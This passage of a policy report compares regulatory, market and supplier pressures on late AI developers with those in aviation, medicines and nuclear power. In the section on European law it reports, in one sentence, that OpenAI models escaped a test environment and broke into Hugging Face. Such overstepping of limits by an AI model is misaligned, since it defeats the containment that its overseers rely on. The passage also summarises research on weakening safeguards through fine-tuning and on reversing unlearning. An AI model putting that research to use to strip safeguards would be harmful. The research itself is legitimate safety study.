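No G42 model is publicly known to have reached the company's thresholds. G42's best-known early model, Jais, was a fairly small one for Arabic and English. The company's framework has a sensible shortcut for such models. If a G42 model scores lower on public tests than another company's model that is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below that threshold too. This lets a latecomer save money by relying on an incumbent's expensive tests. The shortcut could fail if the public tests don't measure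 the dangerous skill, or if the latecomer's model is good at that skill and poor at everything else.

### G42's American partners

G42 needed American chips, and the US government worried that the company's ties to China would let Chinese developers use them. In December 2023, G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware. The following April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies also made a binding agreement to develop AI securely and responsibly, with assurances to the US and UAE governments. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that G42 met strict security and reporting requirements.

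This mostly concerned who could obtain the technology, although it resembles a market-access condition. A company could fully secure its chips without ever testing whether its models help with biological weapons. The UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States, which concerned weapons, had the same limitation.

American pressure may still have had an indirect effect. G42 had to convince Microsoft and two governments that it was a responsible company, and publishing a framework was an easy way to help do that. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre funded by Abu Dhabi's government, is a rough comparison. It also made the Seoul promise, and it had released larger models than G42, but METR lists no framework from it. The same government backs both, so state backing alone can't explain why only G42 published. G42's American partnership could explain the difference, but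 so could the fact that TII, as a research centre, had less need to impress customers.

The safety practices that matter most for G42 may be those for data centres. It is building a huge complex in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI plans to run its models. A thief who stole a frontier model there could do more harm with it than anyone could with Jais.

### South Korea's money

South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to build home-grown models with state-funded chips and data. They were Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the AI business of the game company NC, and the start-up Upstage. The models were meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to assess the teams about every six months and drop the weakest until two were left.

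The ministry dropped Naver in the first round, in January 2026, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen and so wasn't independent enough. This shows that a government can attach conditions to its support and enforce them, even against one of the country's largest technology companies. But this condition was about where the technology came from, and the ministry doesn't appear to have required teams to publish a safety framework or test for dangerous capabilities. Naver had written its safety framework more than a year before it joined the programme, so the programme's money can't have been its reason for writing one.

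### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for the AI industry with safety duties, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Officials called it the first law to set safety requirements for frontier AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), though the EU had begun to apply similar duties in August 2025.

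The law sets separate duties for "high-impact" uses and for "high-performance" models, which are those whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers of these models may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the model's life, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A draft notice also required them to submit the results to the government, according to Baker Botts.

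High-impact uses are those that could seriously affect people's lives or rights, such as assessing school pupils. For these uses, companies must provide human oversight, a user protection plan, and records of their safety measures. The rules can apply to small models, but like China's content rules, they mainly concern harm to ordinary users.

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations is very high for a latecomer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active at a time, so it would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is more than nine times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3 in 2025. The rule leaves out some later stages of training, which now take more computation than they used to, but Large 4 is probably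 still well below the threshold.

If so, a model that its developer considers the best open one for cybersecurity would not count as high-performance under South Korean law. Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous latecomers' models are, because these models often match older frontier models with far less of it. South Korea chose its compute threshold partly because the United States had used the same one. For now, the threshold probably covers more of the incumbents' models than South Korean ones.

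Critics disagree about whether the law is too strict or too weak. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls the compute threshold blunt and objects to rules based on reporting procedures instead of performance. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the law is weak by design. The penalties support Min's view. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which even a small company could treat as a minor expense, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

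### India and the other Gulf projects

India's government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The mission pays for computing power, supports start-ups and funds research on safe AI. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a home-grown language model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months.

Even 4,096 H100 chips could not have trained a model above South Korea's threshold. Each performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second in normal training, so all of them running nonstop at full speed for six months would have made about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Real training runs often achieve less than half of full speed. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at most a tenth the size of Mistral Large 4.

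Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for responsible AI frameworks at a summit in New Delhi that month (Kapoor, 2026, *India AI summit*). India's own guidelines, published in November 2025, rely mainly on voluntary measures and existing laws. METR lists no safety framework from Sarvam. For models of this size, testing for bias and errors in India's many languages is probably more urgent than testing whether they can help with biological weapons.

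TII's largest early model, Falcon 180B, was also far below the frontier by 2026. TII trained its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a twenty-fifth of the South Korean threshold. TII released the weights in 2023, so it can't withdraw them, but much better open models have since made them less attractive to an attacker.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and Arabic models. Humain received an American chip approval of the same size as G42's, with similar security conditions. It has no framework on METR's list either. Humain didn't exist when other companies made their promises in Seoul, so it hasn't broken any, but it could have copied G42's framework.

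### Who pays and who checks

In most of these countries, the body that promotes AI also has most of the responsibility for its safety.

| Country | Supported developers | Who promotes AI | Who oversees model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | The French government and Bpifrance | Mainly the EU's AI Office, which also promotes AI |
| UAE | G42, TII | Abu Dhabi's AI council, whose chairman also chairs G42 | No separate regulator |
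| South Korea | Teams in the state programme | The science ministry | The science ministry, with a safety institute |
| India | Sarvam and others | The IT ministry | The IT ministry, with a safety institute inside the IndiaAI Mission |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | The sovereign wealth fund and the national AI authority | The national AI authority, mainly through general ethics principles |

France is the partial exception, because the main regulator answers to the whole EU and can go against the French government's wishes. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires countries to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but no treaty requires this for AI.

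None of these governments is publicly known to have required developers to test for dangerous capabilities as a condition of funding. State backing has therefore done little so far to make developers more careful about severe harm, but there isn't strong evidence that it has made them less careful. Mistral scored badly, but so did xAI and DeepSeek, and France's lobbying did not free Mistral from the EU's rules.

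The two developers that wrote frameworks early had little to test, while Mistral, which is much closer to the frontier, has published the least. This fits Stelling and colleagues' suggestion that companies outside the frontier can make promises more easily. Most state-backed developers also don't yet need the incumbents' most expensive practices. A developer whose model is far weaker than those already available adds little danger, and a few inexpensive tests can confirm that the model is weaker.

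That could change within one model generation, as it did for Z.ai and Moonshot. Governments can most easily set conditions before they provide more chips. South Korea, for example, already ranks its teams on performance and could add a hacking test to that assessment.

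## Which pressures to adopt reach late AI developers

Latecomers in the older industries were most careful when someone could refuse to do business with them and also monitored their work. Late AI developers face some of the same pressures. The strength of these pressures depends on where the developers sell and, above all, on whether they give away their models' weights.

### What European law requires

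The European Union's AI Act is the strictest market-access condition in AI. It covers any company, foreign or not, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced. These developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to the text in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024).

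Companies can comply by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turn the legal duties into procedures. A company must write a safety framework and confirm it at least two weeks before releasing the model. Before release, it must also identify and analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

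The company must also let qualified outsiders evaluate the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions, for a model as safe as one already assessed and for a company that has tried and failed to find evaluators. Zhang and colleagues explain that after release, a company has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

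A latecomer that followed all these rules would have adopted most of the incumbents' practices. But no official has to approve its model before release. The FAA checks a new airline before it flies, whereas an AI developer assesses its own risks and sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several European research and advocacy groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

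The European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. Mistral Large 4 would reach that level after training on about 34 trillion tokens, by the same rule of thumb that puts it well below the Korean threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so the European rule may well cover Large 4. The largest Qwen3 model took only about half as many calculations as the European threshold, because only 22 billion of its parameters are active at a time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

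The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They asked the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the most capable models. That would spare small companies much unnecessary work, but it could also exempt a developer whose model is four months behind the best. An attacker may prefer that model if it is open and the best one is closed.

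### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists all three incumbents, Amazon and Mistral as signatories to the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the five Chinese latecomers are not on the list.

A company that doesn't sign the EU code of practice must still obey the law and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The lighter rules for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 53*). Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

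What a latecomer signs is a poor predictor of how it behaves. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index despite signing everything, and Meta ranked highest among the latecomers without signing anything. But xAI rewrote its safety framework around the code's terms in June 2026, about five weeks before the Commission could enforce the law. This is the clearest sign so far that the European market has changed what a latecomer puts in writing.

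Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

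The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't tell how many latecomers had to answer. A company that ignores a request gets another one, and then risks a fine.

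Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. There is no public record that the Commission had fined a developer or removed a model by then. The threat of exclusion is therefore untested in AI, whereas in aviation the EU had 129 airlines on its list of banned carriers in 2024.

The AI Office is also short of staff. It had 36 people in its evaluation unit in July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 in October (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100. If the rules cover only 5 to 15 companies, 40 people would still be roughly three to eight per company, more than the 1.5 inspectors per airline that the FAA had in 1985. But this comparison makes the AI Office look better staffed than it is, because not all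 40 are inspectors and the drafters expected hundreds of models to pass the computing threshold within a few years.

The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, like the one who exposed Ranbaxy. The channel may help make up for the office's small staff.

It is less clear whether the law covers models that a company uses only internally. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The law generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether it applied in this case. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the law may cover models a company never releases. This matters for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence.

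### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents.

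The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York took both thresholds from California when it amended its law. Meta and Amazon easily pass the revenue threshold, and xAI passes it as part of SpaceX. A young lab with no product stays below it, however capable its model. In California, a lab that passes only the computing threshold has lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents.

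Aviation has no such exemption for newcomers. ValuJet had to satisfy the FAA before it could fly its first two planes. One reason to exempt small AI companies is that paperwork is hardest on a company with few staff. The exemption also makes sense if only rich companies can build dangerous models, but latecomers can now match fairly recent frontier models with far less computing power. A lab can also raise billions of dollars long before it earns $500 million.

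The penalty is also small for a large company. Ranbaxy's American settlement was 500 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The law probably has more influence through embarrassment, because a company must publish its promises and others can catch it breaking them. But a company can avoid that embarrassment by promising less, as xAI's disappearing thresholds suggest.

### American release controls and auditors

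The federal government has acted more forcefully than either state, but less predictably. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

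Both companies are incumbents, and the government isn't publicly known to have treated a latecomer the same way. In early November, the government was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A country that wants a Category 1 aviation rating can read the eight elements the FAA will check, but an AI company that wants to satisfy American officials has no such list. It may therefore learn to avoid angering them without learning to build safer models.

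Government testing is a milder form of inspection. CAISI and AISI can find dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but AISI has no regulation to enforce. Both mainly test the model itself, so they would not normally discover that a company had ignored its own framework or, like ValuJet, had not made sure that workers were trained.

Auditors might discover such failures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports that they have until 31 December to hire the auditors (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The six include two companies that this report counts as latecomers, Meta and SpaceX, but not Amazon, Mistral or the Chinese developers.

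It is too early to judge the audits. The accord is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that hires its own auditor may choose an undemanding one. Ranbaxy hired the laboratory whose AIDS-drug results turned out to be false. But if the auditors can interview staff and read internal test results, they will see things that are not in any published framework.

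### Chips and cloud computing

A company that can't get advanced chips can't train a frontier model, and most of those chips are American designs. The United States therefore has leverage over AI latecomers, much like a reactor supplier has over a country new to nuclear power. It has used that leverage mainly to hold back rivals and prevent the theft or resale of chips.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed a gap in these controls that had let Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is triggered by the customer's nationality, and there is no sign that Moonshot could avoid it by publishing a safety framework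 or testing its models more thoroughly.

The security conditions on G42's American chips come closer to a safety requirement, but no government is publicly known to have required dangerous-capability tests as a condition of access to chips.

Denying chips could still make AI safer by slowing the latecomers down. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions. But the incumbents might not use the extra time that way, since they also compete with each other.

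The same rule could make the latecomers less careful. A developer short of chips has less computing power for safety tests. A developer that is denied the market or the chips regardless of how it behaves also has nothing to gain from behaving better. Lithuania's ban on electricity from Ostrovets had the same weakness. Chips would be a stronger incentive if companies that passed certain safety tests could buy more of them, but an American government that sees China as its main rival is unlikely to offer that to Moonshot.

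### Customers, insurers and courts

Businesses have some reason to ask AI suppliers for safety documents. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model wants to know whether the chatbot will leak data or insult customers. European law requires developers to give such buyers information about a model's abilities and limits, although it exempts open-source models without systemic risk. The AI Office has also opened a channel for these buyers to report problems. Stanford found that developers selling to businesses disclose more, which is consistent with customers asking for documents but doesn't show that they do.

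There is little evidence that buyers ask about the most serious dangers. Even well-informed customers would demand too little protection, because most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people who never bought it. Airline passengers want planes to be well maintained because they are in danger if the planes aren't, but a bank that uses Kimi loses nothing if a stranger uses another copy of Kimi to attack a hospital.

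Price and reliability influence buyers. The Chinese legal commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the software company Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software. The June order against Anthropic gave European companies another reason to switch. An American safety or security measure may thus have led customers to switch to latecomers with weaker safeguards.

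Regulators worry that companies may be taking on serious risks by adopting cheaper Chinese models, sometimes unknowingly, because other software can contain these models (Hodge 2026, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*). A company that doesn't know which model it has bought can't ask the developer for a system card.

Insurers could demand evidence of safety before covering a company, but so far some have preferred to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause excluding harm from generative AI to general liability policies. The exclusion gives customers a reason to be careful about using AI, but it leaves insurers with no reason to inspect the developer.

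Lawsuits have had more visible effects, at least when the harm has an identifiable victim. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, a young chatbot company, over her son's suicide. A year later, after more lawsuits and growing pressure from regulators, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. A court would have more trouble linking a cyberattack to one of several models the attacker might have used.

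### Borrowing safety work

Safety practices are easier to copy in AI than in any of the older industries. A country new to nuclear power spends years training operators, whereas an AI developer can download safety tools in an afternoon. Meta, OpenAI and Mistral all offer free models that screen text for harmful content, and AISI gives away its testing software. The European code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and equipment.

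These tools don't remove the whole cost, since a company still has to run the filter on every request and decide what to do when a test goes badly. But cost is a weak excuse for a latecomer that runs no public tests.

A latecomer can also copy an incumbent's model through distillation, which means sending the stronger model many prompts, recording its answers and training its own model to give similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation copied Claude's caution as well as its skill, an incumbent might have less reason to worry about the resulting models.

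The evidence suggests that further training can easily weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on harmless instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests it obeyed rose from 0.3% to 16%, although nobody had tried to remove its safeguards. The new examples trained the model to be helpful, which partly undid its earlier training to refuse harmful requests.

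A latecomer that wants coding ability will mostly collect answers about code, which contain few refusals for its model to learn from. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that adding a few hundred examples of safe answers made Llama models substantially safer, although too many made them refuse harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Safe behaviour can therefore pass from one model to another, but the developer has to choose to include such examples.

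Models can also pick up traits that are not visible in the training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This worked only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model, so a model that a Chinese developer built on its own base model probably wouldn't pick up Claude's character this way.

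Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can lead to other kinds. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that researchers trained to write insecure code and that then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A latecomer that trains on another model's answers should therefore test the finished model as thoroughly as if it had written the data itself.

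### Models that nobody can recall

Open weights weaken nearly every pressure in this comparison. American officials can stop an Indian factory's drugs at the border, but anyone in Europe can download an open-weight Chinese model from a website in any country without a permit. If the European Commission later orders the developer to withdraw the model, the copies on users' computers will keep working.

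A developer that releases its weights also has less to lose if a market excludes it, because people who download them usually pay it nothing. European pressure is likely to work better on a company that also sells services in Europe. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba is the clearest example, because Siemens is a customer of its cloud business. A start-up that mainly wants prestige and users could ignore the EU more easily.

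Users can also undo the safeguards. Developers have tried to make open models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, although it only partly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

Governments still have some control over how people use open models. European courts have jurisdiction over European companies that build products on a Chinese model, whatever the model's developer does. China could also restrict exports of the weights of its most advanced models, and 虎嗅网 suggests that Chinese developers might risk such restrictions if they commit too fully to the European market. Such restrictions could slow the spread of dangerous models, but their purpose would be to protect Chinese technology.

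Defenders of open weights can reply that secrecy is a bigger obstacle to inspection than borders are. Any university can examine Kimi's weights, but nobody outside Anthropic can examine Claude's without the company's permission. EU agencies have been testing Chinese open-weight models on secure computers, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). They aim to learn what different models can and can't do, as part of a wider effort to improve Europe's defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks (Chang, 2026, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*).

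In one respect, outsiders can inspect an open model better than a drug. Testing one pill reveals little about the next batch, but CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 apply to every unaltered copy because the copies are identical. Outside testers also don't have to trust the developer's own documents, the kind of evidence that both Ranbaxy and South Korea's cable suppliers faked.

But testers inspect the weights after the release. If they find that an open model can help make a biological weapon, they can warn people and strengthen other defences, but they can't get the model back. They also can't directly learn from the weights how the company treats its staff's warnings or whether it would have held back a more dangerous model. Open weights are therefore most useful for checking models that turn out to be fairly safe. For a model close to a dangerous level of capability, outsiders would need access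 before the weights are public, and only the developer or a government can arrange that.

### The pressures across four industries

The table compares how far each pressure reaches a latecomer. The last column describes AI in December 2026.

| Pressure | Airlines | Medicines | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a market | Strong, because the US and EU can restrict or ban flights | Strong for exporters, but weaker when a drug is scarce | Weak, because most electricity stays at home | Possible in the EU but untested, and weak for open weights |
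| Inspection of actual work | Regulators check staff and aircraft, with varying quality | The FDA visits plants, and finds more when it gives no notice | National regulators inspect, and foreign experts visit by invitation | Government testers examine models, and six American companies have agreed to hire auditors |
| Supplier leverage | Some, since manufacturers train crews and officials | Little | Strong, since the supplier builds the plant and trains staff | Strong control over chips, but not tied to safety tests |
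| Customers | Passengers can avoid an airline but can't easily judge its safety | Donors require WHO approval, while most buyers choose by price | Few buyers can choose their plant | Some want documents, but most harm would fall on others |
| Lawsuits and fines | Airlines pay for crashes, which are easy to trace | Large fines, but harm is hard to trace | Operators are liable, usually up to a limit | Some effect on visible harm, little on catastrophes |
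| Cheap copying | Manuals are available, but training takes time | Standards are public, but careful production costs more | Advice is plentiful, but experience takes years | Tools and methods are often free |
| Stopping a dangerous product | Regulators can ground planes | Companies can recall batches, though patients may have taken some | Regulators can shut down reactors | Developers can withdraw hosted models but not downloaded weights |
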